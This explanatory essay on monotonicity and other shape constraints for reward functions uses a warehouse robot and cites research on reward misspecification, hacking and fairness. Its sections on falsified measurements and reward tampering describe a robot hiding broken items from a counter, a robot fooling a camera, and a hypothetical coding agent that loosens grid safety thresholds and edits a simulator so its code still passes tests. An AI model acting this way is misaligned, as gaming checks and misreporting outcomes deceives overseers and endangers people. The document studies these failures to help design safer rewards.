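With several features, sets of outcomes take the place of thresholds. A set is upward-closed if, for any outcome in it, it also contains every outcome at least as good on every feature. P has at least as high an expected reward as Q under every monotone reward if and only if P is at least as likely as Q to land in each upward-closed set. The condition is necessary because a reward of 1 inside such a set and 0 outside is monotone, and its expected value is the probability of landing in the set. To see that it is sufficient, suppose r is a monotone reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Its expected value is the integral, over t from 0 to 1, of the probability that r exceeds t, and the outcomes with r above t form an upward-closed set.

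A monotone reward can give a higher expected reward to a robot that breaks more items on average. Suppose two robots make the same number of deliveries, but one breaks eight items in one shift out of eight and none in the others, while the second breaks two every shift. The first averages one breakage per shift and the second averages two. If the reward is the same for zero, one or two breakages and much lower for any more, the second robot has the higher expected reward.

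Uncertainty also allows several policies together to rule out another that none of them rules out alone. Take three policies that always deliver ten parcels:

| Policy | No breakages | Three breakages | Eight breakages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Gamble | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Mixed | 20% | 40% | 40% |

Steady does not dominate Mixed, because Mixed sometimes breaks nothing. Gamble does not dominate Mixed either, because Gamble breaks eight items more often. But a coin toss between Steady and Gamble gives probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, which dominates Mixed. The coin toss's expected reward is the average of Steady's and Gamble's, so under every monotone reward at least one of those two policies scores at least as high as Mixed. In general, with finitely many policies and outcomes, some monotone reward makes a policy the unique best exactly when no alternative, and no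 random choice among alternatives, matches or dominates it. This follows from the minimax theorem, which lets us swap the order in which the reward and the mixture are chosen.

### What recorded rewards add

So far the constraint has worked without data. A fitted model also has to match the judgements that annotators made, and monotonicity carries those judgements to outcomes nobody recorded. Treat the fitted scores of the recorded shifts as exact, and let y_k be the score of recorded outcome k. If that outcome is at least as good as x on every feature, then r(x) ≤ y_k. The highest reward that a monotone model may give x is therefore

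cap(x) = the smallest y_k among recorded outcomes that equal or beat x on every feature,

with no limit if there are none. A model can actually reach this cap. Improving x only removes recorded outcomes from the comparison, so the cap itself never falls as x improves. It also passes through every recorded score, provided that those scores do not already violate monotonicity.

The lowest reward the constraint permits for an outcome x is the largest score among recorded outcomes that x equals or beats. Gamarnik and Gaudio (2020), in *Estimation of Monotone Multi-Index Models*, use this lower limit to extend fitted values from the data to new inputs.

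If the warehouse's records cover every combination of up to ten deliveries and up to three breakages, they include four shifts with ten deliveries, which score 10, 6.6, 4.4 and 3.4. All four are at least as good as a shift with ten deliveries and eight breakages, so the constraint caps that shift's score at the lowest of the four, 3.4, well below the parabola's 16.4.

Monotonicity sets no limit on the reward for the fast shift, which has thirty deliveries and eight breakages. An upper limit would have to come from a recorded shift that equals or beats it, and no recorded shift has as many deliveries. There is no lower limit either, because no recorded shift has as many breakages.

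Missing caps are common when there are many features. The probability that Jacobovic and Zuk calculate applies here too, with one new outcome and 999 recorded ones drawn in the same way. The new outcome lacks a cap less than 1% of the time with two independent features, but about 77% of the time with ten. These figures probably understate the problem during training, because searching for high rewards can push a policy toward outcomes without caps.

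### Adding a limit on the slope

A Lipschitz constraint fills in some of the missing caps. Beliakov (2026), in *Fitting scattered data with optional monotonicity constraints on GPU*, gives the tightest bounds on a function whose slope cannot exceed M. At any point x, its value is at most

min over k of [y_k + M × distance(x, x_k)],

and at least the largest value of y_k − M × distance(x, x_k). If the function must also be monotone, the upper bound counts only the features on which x is better than the recorded point.

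With a separate limit for each feature, the derivation goes as follows. Let L_d be the most that one parcel can add and L_b the most that one breakage can subtract. Start at a recorded shift with d_k deliveries and b_k breakages, and change one feature at a time until it matches x. An extra parcel raises the reward by at most L_d, and one breakage fewer raises it by at most L_b. Changes for the worse cannot raise it. The cap is therefore

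cap(d, b) = min over k of [y_k + L_d × max(0, d − d_k) + L_b × max(0, b_k − b)].

Suppose the designers are confident that no parcel is worth more than one point, so L_d = 1. The recorded shift with ten deliveries and three breakages, which scores 3.4, gives the lowest cap on the fast shift's score. Twenty more parcels add at most 20 points and five more breakages add nothing, so the cap is 23.4. Recorded shifts with three breakages and fewer deliveries give the same cap, because each recorded parcel is worth exactly one point, and all other recorded shifts give a higher cap.

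Monotonicity still lowers this bound. Without it, each extra breakage could raise the reward. At 3.4 points per item, the tightest limit that fits the data, five further breakages could add 17 points, raising the cap to 40.4.

Requiring diminishing returns in deliveries would limit the fast shift's reward to 23.4 without a separate slope limit, because the recorded parcels are worth one point each and later ones could be worth no more. Either way, the limit on the reward is far too loose. Ten deliveries without breakage earn 10 points, and the constraints allow a model to give the fast shift more than twice that.

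The lower bound is just as far away. If a breakage can lower the score by at most 3.4 points, the fast shift must score at least 3.4 − 5 × 3.4 = −13.6. Beliakov's method takes the midpoint of the two bounds, which minimizes the worst-case error. Here it would give 4.9, with an error of up to 18.5. A more cautious designer could use the lower bound as the reward. This reward never overrates an outcome if the recorded scores and the limits are correct, but it also gives low scores to new outcomes that deserve high ones.

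### Which constraint excludes the fast shift?

The designers need a statement about how many parcels can make up for a broken item. *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models* (2013) gives an exact test for whether a restricted range of trade-off weights determines which of two outcomes is better. The test checks only the extreme weights in the range, because every other permitted weighting is a combination of them.

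Suppose the scaled dominance constraint requires each broken item to lower the reward by at least as much as C deliveries raise it. The fast shift delivers 20 more parcels than the careful shift but breaks eight more items. If only breakages affect the reward, the careful shift scores higher. If each broken item offsets exactly C deliveries, the careful shift scores at least as high as the fast one when 8C ≥ 20. The fast shift can therefore never be the unique best when C is 2.5 or more. This also holds for nonlinear rewards, because going from the careful shift to the fast one adds 2.5 parcels for every extra item broken, and the constraint prevents any part of that path from raising the reward.

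The recorded judgements allow no rate above C = 1 across the whole range. At that rate, the gain from five extra parcels can at most cancel the loss from five extra breakages. The remaining fifteen parcels add at most 15 points, so the cap is 18.4.

The designers could instead require a larger penalty only where they have no data. If every breakage after the third lowers the score by at least three points, the cap on the fast shift's score falls to 23.4 − 15 = 8.4, and the careful shift scores higher. But at thirty-two deliveries the cap is 10.4, so an even faster robot could still outscore the careful one.

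Only a bound that applies regardless of the number of deliveries permanently rules out the combination, such as the earlier rule that no shift with five or more breakages scores above 0, the reward for an idle robot. The table gives the highest reward each set of rules allows for thirty deliveries and eight breakages.

| Rules, in addition to the recorded scores | Highest permitted reward |
|---|---|
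| Monotonicity | No limit |
| Slope limits of 1 per parcel and 3.4 per item, without monotonicity | 40.4 |
| Monotonicity and at most 1 point per parcel | 23.4 |
| The same, and each item costs at least what a parcel earns | 18.4 |
| Monotonicity, at most 1 point per parcel, and at least 3 points lost per item after the third | 8.4 |
| Monotonicity, and no shift with five or more breakages beats an idle robot | 0 |

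Combining the bound on heavy breakage with the limit of one point per parcel still allows 23.4 for thirty deliveries and four breakages.

Asking an annotator may be easier than choosing a rule. *Cautious Learning of Multiattribute Preferences* (2022) describes a method that predicts a preference only if every utility function compatible with the recorded comparisons implies it. With monotonicity and both slope limits, the fast shift's lead over the careful one can range from −23.6 to +13.4 points, so the method would make no prediction for this pair.

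An annotator can compare written descriptions of the two shifts, so no robot has to break anything. If the annotator prefers the careful shift and the model ranks the shifts the same way, the fast shift can score no more than 10. Monotonicity then extends this cap to every shift with at most thirty deliveries and at least eight breakages. A shift with thirty-one deliveries falls outside the cap and could again score up to 11.

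### When the reward comes from behaviour

The caps depend on knowing the scores of some outcomes. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with less information, because it infers a reward from a person's behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe three common assumptions about how behaviour relates to reward: the person always acts optimally, chooses better actions exponentially more often, or maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. Under most such assumptions, different rewards can lead to the same behaviour, so even unlimited observation leaves a set of candidate rewards. This is called partial identifiability.

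A shape constraint removes candidates from this set. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study the case where both the true reward and the learned one must belong to a restricted class. They prove that the restriction never increases the ambiguity and can reduce it. If the class contains only one reward, no ambiguity remains.

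Some of their negative results concern rewards that have to work in a new environment. If the transition probabilities or the discount factor change even slightly, many kinds of behavioural data cannot guarantee that the inferred reward will still rank policies correctly. For every true reward, another reward fits the original behaviour equally well but differs substantially after the change. Restricting the class of rewards avoids some of these results. For instance, if the reward may depend on the current state and action but not on the next state, the learner can no longer shift reward between possible next states while keeping the average the same.

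This benefit holds only if the true reward belongs to the class and the learning algorithm always stays within that class. Even then, a wrong assumption about the environment may lead to a wrong reward, and Skalse and Abate conclude that the overall picture is "still mostly unchanged".

They also show that requiring every reward to have the same overall size does not prevent rewards that rank policies in opposite orders from producing nearly identical behaviour. The proof takes a tiny reward and its negative and adds the same large potential-based shaping term to both. The shaping gives both rewards the required size but does not change how they rank policies. The two sums are almost equal, so any behavioural model that responds continuously to the reward predicts almost the same behaviour for both.

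A monotonicity constraint on one-step rewards can fail in the same way. Suppose two rewards share a shaping term that subtracts two points whenever the warehouse robot breaks an item and adds them all back when the shift ends. The first reward also adds 0.01 points per breakage, and the second subtracts 0.01. Each breakage then earns −1.99 points under the first and −2.01 under the second, so both satisfy the rule that breaking an item never earns a positive reward at that step. After three breakages and the end of the shift, the returns are +0.03 and −0.03. A constraint on the return would rule out the first reward, which makes breakage increase the return, however small the increase.

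## How can bad outcomes score well without breaking the constraint?

Suppose an engineer has proved that the warehouse reward, r, never rises with the number of broken items, b. An undominated shift, such as the fast one with thirty deliveries and eight breakages, can still rank highest. The reward can also be flat but too high across some region without breaking the rule. The proof covers only how r depends on b and the number of deliveries, d. Those two numbers may omit something important about a shift, the sensors may have measured them wrongly, and training may not use r as the designers intended.

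### Features that nobody included

Suppose the robot can make one more delivery for every ten centimetres closer it drives to the people in the warehouse. The reward has no input for clearance, so it rises by one point with each extra delivery. The designers might add a rule that the reward must never fall as clearance grows, but the reward already satisfies that rule, because changing clearance alone does not affect it.

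Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse this problem in general in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a state of the world has L attributes, and a person's utility U strictly increases with each one. A resource limit, C(s) ≤ 0, determines which states are possible. C also increases with every attribute, so at the limit, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot maximises a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes and strictly increases with each of those. The proxy therefore satisfies every monotonicity constraint the designers could write for its inputs.

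If the state settles down, every attribute omitted from the proxy provably ends at its minimum. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. This isn't necessarily a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable.

Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the two proxy attributes start at 1 and the other two at 7. Suppose also that the two attributes in each pair stay equal as they change.

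| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout. Utility rises at first and then falls below its starting value.

The loss is small here because the omitted attributes stop at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which it has no limit:

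- For every utility level u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

Fully optimising the proxy then brings utility down to u or below, whatever u is. Among the possible states with utility of at least u, one has the highest proxy score. Lowering the omitted attribute in that state frees resources to raise a proxy attribute, which increases the proxy score. The new state must have utility below u, because its proxy score is higher than that of any state with utility of at least u. A robot that keeps pursuing the highest proxy score must therefore end up in a state with utility below u.

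The first condition holds, for example, when each attribute contributes separately to utility and to resource use, and when, as an attribute grows, resource use rises by at least some minimum rate and the utility gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero. Diminishing returns in what people want can therefore make omitting an attribute more harmful.

The theorem covers only proxies that strictly increase. A proxy that levels off once revenue and engagement each reach 5 still never falls when either rises, and it gives the system no reason to push them further. But the designers would have to know where to level it off. A state with 5 for revenue, 5 for engagement and nothing else would also score the same as the best state.

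Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that other remedies work if utility is concave and the resource function C is convex. One is to make the robot hold every omitted attribute at its starting value. If the proxy equals utility with those values filled in, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. They acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot leave a large, unknown set of attributes alone.

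A person could also revise the proxy at regular intervals, or switch the robot off. In the worst case, the best guarantee comes from switching it off immediately, because the robot might destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain on the proxy. The guarantee improves if the robot is efficient, meaning roughly that it gives up an omitted attribute only when this helps the proxy. The person should then build the proxy from the attributes with the highest sensitivity,

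(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

which is the utility gained per unit of resources. Close to the current state, every gain on this proxy also raises utility.

In the recommendation example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ). At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for the other two, so the designers' proxy is the right one. When all four attributes are at 5, their sensitivities are equal and the person should stop. A third remedy puts the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy, holds the others fixed, and keeps updating which attributes it selects. It converges to the best possible state.

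These updates require someone who can judge the sensitivity of attributes outside the current proxy, so they help much more when an attribute is known but hard to include than when nobody has thought of it.

### Correct signs, wrong weights

A reward can also mislead when it includes every relevant feature with the correct sign. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. Each room has a non-negative weight, and the robot's reward is the sum of the weights of the rooms it cleans.

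| Intended weights (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy weights | A choice the proxy gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Attic alone beats bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Attic and bedroom beat kitchen alone |

In the last row, the proxy assigns a value of 2 to the attic and bedroom together and 1 to the kitchen, while the intended values are 2.5 and 3. The proxy satisfies monotonicity for every room. Because it weights the rooms equally, it also satisfies the dominance rule that the kitchen should count at least as much as the bedroom, and the bedroom at least as much as the attic.

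A scaled rule would solve this example. Suppose the designers also know that the kitchen is worth at least twice as much as the bedroom. The kitchen's weight must then be at least the combined weight of the attic and bedroom. Any proxy that obeys these rules ranks all eight possible sets of rooms in the intended order, apart from ties.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a proxy reward and an intended reward hackable, for a given set of policies, if they rank some two policies in the set in opposite orders. Otherwise the pair is unhackable, and raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected intended return. Suppose the intended reward is not constant and the set includes all policies that choose actions at random with fixed probabilities in each state. They prove that an unhackable proxy must then either rank every policy exactly as the intended reward does or be constant.

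The first row of the table no longer holds if policies can be random. Suppose one robot cleans the attic half the time and does nothing otherwise, while another always cleans the kitchen. The proxy with weights (1, 1, 0) gives them returns of 0.5 and 0, but their intended returns are 0.5 and 1.

The proof uses the fact that expected return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Policies with equal proxy return therefore lie on a flat surface in the space of these visit frequencies. If the intended reward's surfaces are tilted differently, a small change in behaviour can raise the proxy return while lowering the intended return. The result still holds among only nearly optimal policies for the proxy, or among only nearly deterministic ones. For a finite set of policies whose visit frequencies are not all the same, there is always an unhackable proxy that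 is not constant and does not rank the policies exactly as the intended reward does.

This standard is very demanding for a shape constraint. Inequalities usually allow many rewards, and if two of them rank random policies differently, at least one ranks them differently from the intended reward. But the definition also counts disagreements that training would never encounter. Skalse, Howe and colleagues consider it arguably too strict, and give the example of an agent that might solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. A policy like that, with low proxy reward and high intended reward, makes the two rewards hackable even though optimisation is unlikely to find it.

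*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a weaker definition that compares the trained policy with a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the intended reward under the base policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces less intended reward than the base policy does. The warehouse's fast shift would count as hacking only if the designers valued it less than what the robot did before. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a proxy and proves that the corrected proxy is not hackable in this weaker sense.

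Small errors in the weights can still lead to bad outcomes. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can average a twentieth of its real goal's reward per step by staying in a state that is useful only as a step towards that goal. Reaching the goal would lower its average reward because it would then have to spend a long period elsewhere. Suppose a warehouse robot earns 100 points for a delivery that takes 1,000 steps, and 5 points for each step on the charger. Deliveries average 0.1 points per step, so the robot stays on the charger. The designers were right that charging is good, and the reward would still satisfy a rule that more charging never lowers it.

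### How much would the designers have to specify?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) estimate how many bits of information about the intended reward a proxy must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it.

They compare two ways of acting without information. An untrained humanoid robot will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises the output of an untrained network might rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal, which they expect to be catastrophic. Let ε be the average value of maximising the best such uninformed reward, plus half a standard deviation. The safety threshold V lies between ε and the value of the best uninformed policy. For the proxy to reach the threshold,

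bits ≥ D / p.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two yes-or-no variables that come out "yes" with probabilities V and ε. Each outcome has a probability that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over possible environments, and p is the highest of these averages.

If V is 0.5 and ε is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy then needs about four million bits. Each comparison conveys at most one bit, so the designers would need at least four million comparisons. Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be far larger in practice. In their example of a coding agent, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the designers might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

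The theorem assumes that the intended reward for one outcome gives no information about the reward for any other. Shape constraints are useful only when this is false. In the warehouse, one judgement about the fast shift capped the reward for every shift with at most thirty deliveries and at least eight breakages. Marklund and colleagues extend their result to groups of outcomes that share a reward, but the groups must still be independent, and monotonicity would link them. Their bound therefore doesn't apply to an intended reward that the designers know to be monotone. It may be more accurate for the many properties of an outcome that no rule covers.

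They also prove that a proxy with very little information can be useful if the agent doesn't optimise it too hard. For any positive number of bits, some proxy improves on the best uninformed policy when a strong enough penalty keeps the agent close to such policies, provided that some of them turn out better than others.

### Falsified measurements

The warehouse reward depends on b, the number of broken items that a counter reports. If the robot pushes the broken items under a shelf, the counter reports b = 0 and the reward model scores the shift as if nothing broke. The monotonicity constraint still holds because it relates the reward to the reported number.

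A stricter constraint can make hiding more worthwhile. In a shift with ten deliveries and eight breakages, hiding the broken items might take as long as eight deliveries. Under the reward with the flat tail, the robot would then score 3.4 by leaving them in view and 2 by hiding them and making only two deliveries. If the designers instead capped the score at 0 for any shift with five or more counted breakages, the robot would do better by hiding them.

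Reward tampering means interfering with the process that produces the reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking. They cite a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed itself between the object and the camera, which fooled the reward model. Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical coding agent that manages an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. A constraint that more outages never raise the reward would still hold while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grew.

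Skalse, Howe and colleagues point out that a reward function can in principle prohibit tampering if the state description captures its effects. The warehouse designers could check the counter against the stock records and treat every missing item as broken. If they always use the highest number of breakages consistent with the records, monotonicity ensures that the reward can't exceed the score for the actual number, so the robot gains nothing by hiding an item. The robot could still defeat this check by putting a broken item back on its shelf, where the records would list it as intact.

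### Features inside a network

When a reward model reads text, engineers might constrain useful features among the numbers the network computes, but they would first have to find out which numbers matter. The model's final layer adds up numbers that are themselves sums of contributions from earlier components, so engineers can divide any score exactly among those components. This is called linear attribution.

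In *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models, Nadaf (2026) compared this calculation with an intervention. He replaced one component's activity on a preferred response with its activity on a rejected response, then measured how much the score changed. He did this for 64 components in each of two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, which each have about 8 billion parameters.

If attribution predicted causal importance, the rank correlation between the two methods would be close to 1. The average was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. On a helpfulness example in Skywork, the component with the largest attributed contribution (5.60 points) was in the last layer, but replacing the activity of a component in the first layer had the largest effect (30.31 points). Nadaf suggests that other paths can compensate for a change in a late component, but nothing later can make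 up for the loss of an early one.

The evidence is thin, since the experiment used one pair of responses for each of three qualities in each model. It also examined whole components, not named features such as "disclosure". But it shows why restricting the sign of an internal weight may not do what engineers expect. Adding an address to a response could change other internal numbers and raise the reward through them, just as it could through an unrestricted summary of the text.

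Labels for internal features can be misleading too. Nadaf extracted directions in the networks' activity for six concepts, added each one, and measured how the score changed. In Skywork, the score rose by 0.77 points per unit of "confidence" and 0.71 per unit of "hedging", which are close to opposites. Both directions probably contained something else that the model rewards, such as general quality. A constraint on either would therefore have restricted more than the labeled concept. Comparing matched responses with and without an address is a more direct test.

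### A flipped sign

A simple programming error can reverse a reward that is otherwise correct. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe such an error at OpenAI. They were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. The policy was supposed to maximise

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)),

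where x is the passage, y the continuation, π the policy and ρ the original language model. The second term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting point.

A bug introduced while reorganising the code flipped the sign of the reward. Flipping the reward alone would usually produce gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so training still favoured natural language. In effect, the policy maximised −r minus the usual penalty. Annotators had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, and the model soon produced nothing else, however innocent the passage. The researchers were asleep during training and found out only when it had finished.

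A monotonicity test would have caught this only if engineers had run it on the number that reached the policy update. If the reward model itself was correct, a test of that model would have passed, and even a formal proof about r would have held, because r did fall as text became more explicit. Engineers could have sent an ordinary continuation and an explicit one through the whole training program and checked which received the higher value.

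Average scores would have been less informative because Ziegler and colleagues had normalised the reward model to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the original model's text, and reversing the sign changes neither. Restricting the reward's sign would have helped. If a reward can only lie between −1 and 0, as in one of Verma and Metcalf's experiments, a positive value at the policy update means that the sign has been reversed.

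The constraint can also have the wrong sign. If an engineer enters breakage as a beneficial feature, a hard constraint forces the reward to rise or stay flat as breakages increase, for every possible shift, and a certification program with the same setting will approve it. Held-out comparisons would reveal the error only if they included shifts with different numbers of breakages.

*Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, discusses a more extreme version of the problem, in which a small fault could make a system that contains a complete description of what people value, V, maximise −V and seek out the worst possible outcome. One apparent solution is to add a harmless event to the system's objective, such as the creation of a piece of paper with a particular code written on it, and rate that event worse than anything else. A reversed system would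 then produce pieces of paper. The article argues that this would fail because a system able to design its successor would recognise that the event is a danger only because its own objective mentions it, and would leave it out of the successor's objective.

Arbital suggests that early systems should instead give all very bad outcomes the same label, so that a reversed system could not identify the worst one. For the warehouse robot, this favours the reward with the flat tail. With its sign flipped, that reward would make the robot break three items but give it no reason to break a fourth, whereas a penalty that kept growing would make it break as many as it could. However, when the sign is correct, the flat tail gives the robot no reason to stop after the third breakage.

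### A policy that pursues something else

A correct reward with reliable inputs still doesn't determine what the trained policy will do in new situations. Suppose every breakage during training makes a loud crash, and the robot learns to avoid crashes. This earns the same reward as avoiding breakages, so training doesn't correct it. In a warehouse with thick carpets, the robot breaks things quietly. The reward model would give this behavior a low score, but engineers normally stop using it once training ends.

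Designers with an explicit reward function know more than the scores it gave during training, and they could try to build that knowledge into the agent. They might put a copy of the function inside the policy network for it to query. They might let the agent learn how its environment behaves but use the explicit reward to evaluate its plans. They might also look for the network's internal representation of its goal and train that representation to match the function.

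Access to the reward function may not be enough. The function scores every possible outcome, but an agent's planning will only ever use some of those scores. A second reward function could agree with the first except that it gives its highest score to overwriting the memory where the agent's reward is stored. If planning has never involved that outcome, the scores it has used fit both functions equally well, and the agent's plans could suit either. It is also unclear whether capable agents will have separate parts for planning and for reward. Marklund and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that the agent maximises its proxy, and they leave open when a trained system with fixed parameters is safe.

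A shape constraint can help during training because the reward stays correct for outcomes outside the recorded data. Engineers can simulate quiet breakages, or shifts with eight breakages, and the robot will lose reward without anyone labeling those shifts. They still have to think of these situations or search for them, and they cannot know everything the robot will meet in use. They could also keep the reward model running after training and reject any plan with a low score. That requires predicting how many items each plan will break, and a plan that breaks eight will pass if the robot predicts zero.

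## Can shape constraints express what people value?

Some values are harder to state than "a warehouse robot should break fewer items" but can still be written as inequalities. Wang and Gupta start with two principles, "do not penalize good attributes" and "favor the less fortunate", for models whose scores decide who gets a benefit, such as credit or a scholarship. They express each principle as a monotonicity constraint. For example, if nothing else changes, a student's score can't fall because their grades are higher or because their school's poverty level is higher.

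Many everyday norms have this form. A babysitter's pay should rise with the hours worked, and a speeding fine should rise with how far the driver exceeded the limit. If two patients in an emergency room are otherwise alike, the one who has waited longer should go first. Wang and Gupta compare such norms to what the philosopher W. D. Ross called prima facie duties, which count in favour of an act but can be outweighed by other duties.

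### How ordinary models break the principles

Wang and Gupta found violations in models trained on three public data sets. The first records whether each of 27,234 law students passed the bar exam. A neural network predicted this from students' undergraduate grades and admission test scores. Among students with a test score of 15, it gave those with a grade average of 2.7 a higher chance of passing than those with 3.5. Among students with a grade average of 2.5, it gave those with a test score of 10 a higher chance than those with 15.

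The second covers 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. An unconstrained model predicted that people five or six months behind on their bills were less likely to default than people two or three months behind. Only 122 customers in the training data were three or more months behind, so the pattern may well be noise.

The third contains 619,327 funding requests from teachers on the website DonorsChoose, with a label for those the site considered "exciting". The unconstrained model gave lower scores to schools at the second-highest poverty level than to schools one level less poor. It also gave higher scores to projects that reached 30 to 100 students than to projects that reached more.

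Wang and Gupta enforced the principles with an additive model, which computes one curve per feature and sums the results. Making a curve non-decreasing guarantees that the model is monotonic in that feature. The table compares test results for this model with and without the constraints.

| Task | Features | Constrained | Measure | Without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
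| Bar exam | 2 | 2 | Accuracy | 94.89% | 94.97% |
| Credit default | 2 | 1 | Accuracy | 81.55% | 81.60% |
| Credit default | 24 | 6 | Accuracy | 82.02% | 80.86% |
| Funding requests | 2 | 2 | AUC | 0.517 | 0.518 |
| Funding requests | 28 | 2 | AUC | 0.746 | 0.746 |

Imposing the principles seems to reduce performance very little, but some of these comparisons are weak evidence. In the law school data, 94.86% of students passed, so predicting a pass for everyone would do nearly as well as any of the models. An AUC of 0.517 means the ranking is barely better than chance. The comparison with 28 features is more informative, and the constraints did not reduce performance in that case.

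Wang and Gupta attribute the one clear loss of test accuracy, in the larger credit model, to the randomness of the sample, because accuracy on the training data hardly changed. That explanation is doubtful if both models were tested on the same 6,000 or so customers. The gap of 1.16 points is about 70 customers, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large unless the two models gave different predictions for more than 1,200 of the test customers.

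A constraint can also be intended to reduce accuracy. Wang and Gupta describe a hypothetical model that learns to score CVs from biased human ratings and marks down people with many years of experience. Correcting this with a constraint would lower the model's accuracy on test data with the same bias.

### Fair to individuals, unfair to groups

A monotonicity constraint compares people who differ in only one attribute, whereas most research on fairness in machine learning compares group averages. Wang and Gupta examine a group standard called one-sided statistical parity, which here requires the average score of poorer applicants to be at least as high as that of richer ones.

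Monotonicity does not guarantee parity. Suppose a college gives richer applicants 8 points for strong grades and 2 for weak ones, and gives poorer applicants one point more in each case. Every poorer applicant scores higher than a richer one with the same grades. But if 90% of richer applicants and 10% of poorer ones have strong grades, richer applicants average 7.4 points and poorer ones average 3.6.

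Wang and Gupta prove a limit on this gap. If scores are non-negative and every combination of other features is at most C times as common among richer applicants as among poorer ones, then the richer group's average score is at most C times the poorer group's. In the college example, C is 9, so the limit on the richer group's average is 32.4, far above the actual 7.4.

Parity does not guarantee monotonicity either. In their example, a sports team accepts every man above a certain height and every woman below it. Men and women have equal chances overall, yet at each height the team accepts only one sex.

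In the funding experiment, the two standards happened to agree. The constraints cut the largest parity violation from 0.00704 to 0.00017 with two features, and from 0.00751 to 0.00261 with 28 features. Wang and Gupta prove that replacing a model with the nearest monotone one never worsens an average measure of the violation, but they also give an example in which the largest violation between two groups grows from 0.85 to 1.2.

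The constraint is also weaker than the principle it came from, because a model that ignores poverty entirely satisfies it without favouring the less fortunate. To ensure that the model favours them, designers have to require a minimum slope, and therefore decide how much a given degree of poverty should count.

### Goods that turn bad in excess

Wang and Gupta mention that sicker patients in the United States get higher priority for transplants. If this rule were written as a monotonicity constraint on illness alone, it would give the highest score to a patient who is too ill to survive the operation.

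Better features can sometimes solve the problem. Let s measure illness from 0 to 1, and suppose that the need for a transplant equals s and the chance of surviving the operation equals 1 − s. If the score is need times chance of survival, it rises with each of them, so it satisfies a monotonicity constraint on both. As a function of illness, the score is s(1 − s), which rises until s = 0.5 and then falls. To write the score this way, designers must know why more of something good eventually becomes bad, and be able to measure that cause separately.

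When designers know only that some best amount exists, they can require the reward to have a single peak. For example, the intended rewards for zero to four safety warnings in a medical answer might be 0, 4, 5, 3 and 0, which a unimodal (single-peaked) model can represent. But if annotators have seen answers with at most two warnings, the reward only rises in the data, and the model may put its peak at ten. The designers therefore also need to know an upper limit for the peak. That limit would have to vary between questions, since an answer about mixing two medicines needs more warnings than one about a blister.

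### Features whose worth depends on context

Including someone else's home address in an answer, which has so far been our clear example of a bad outcome, is sometimes the right thing to do. For example, a user may supply a friend's address and ask for help formatting a delivery label. The right answer contains the address, but a constraint that disclosure never raises the reward would prevent the model from scoring that answer higher than one without it.

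An additive model cannot handle this at all, because each feature's contribution is the same whatever the other features are. A lattice or a network could take in a context flag c and obey a different rule in each case:

∂r/∂disclosure ≤ 0 if c = 0, and ∂r/∂disclosure ≥ 0 if c = 1.

The trapezoid constraint works similarly, but uses an answer's rating instead of the flag. In the address example, designers must list the contexts that matter, know the right direction in each, and detect which one applies. Ten yes-or-no properties of a conversation define 1,024 contexts, although many would presumably share a rule. People can also exploit flaws in detection, for example by falsely claiming to have permission when the flag turns on for any user who claims it.

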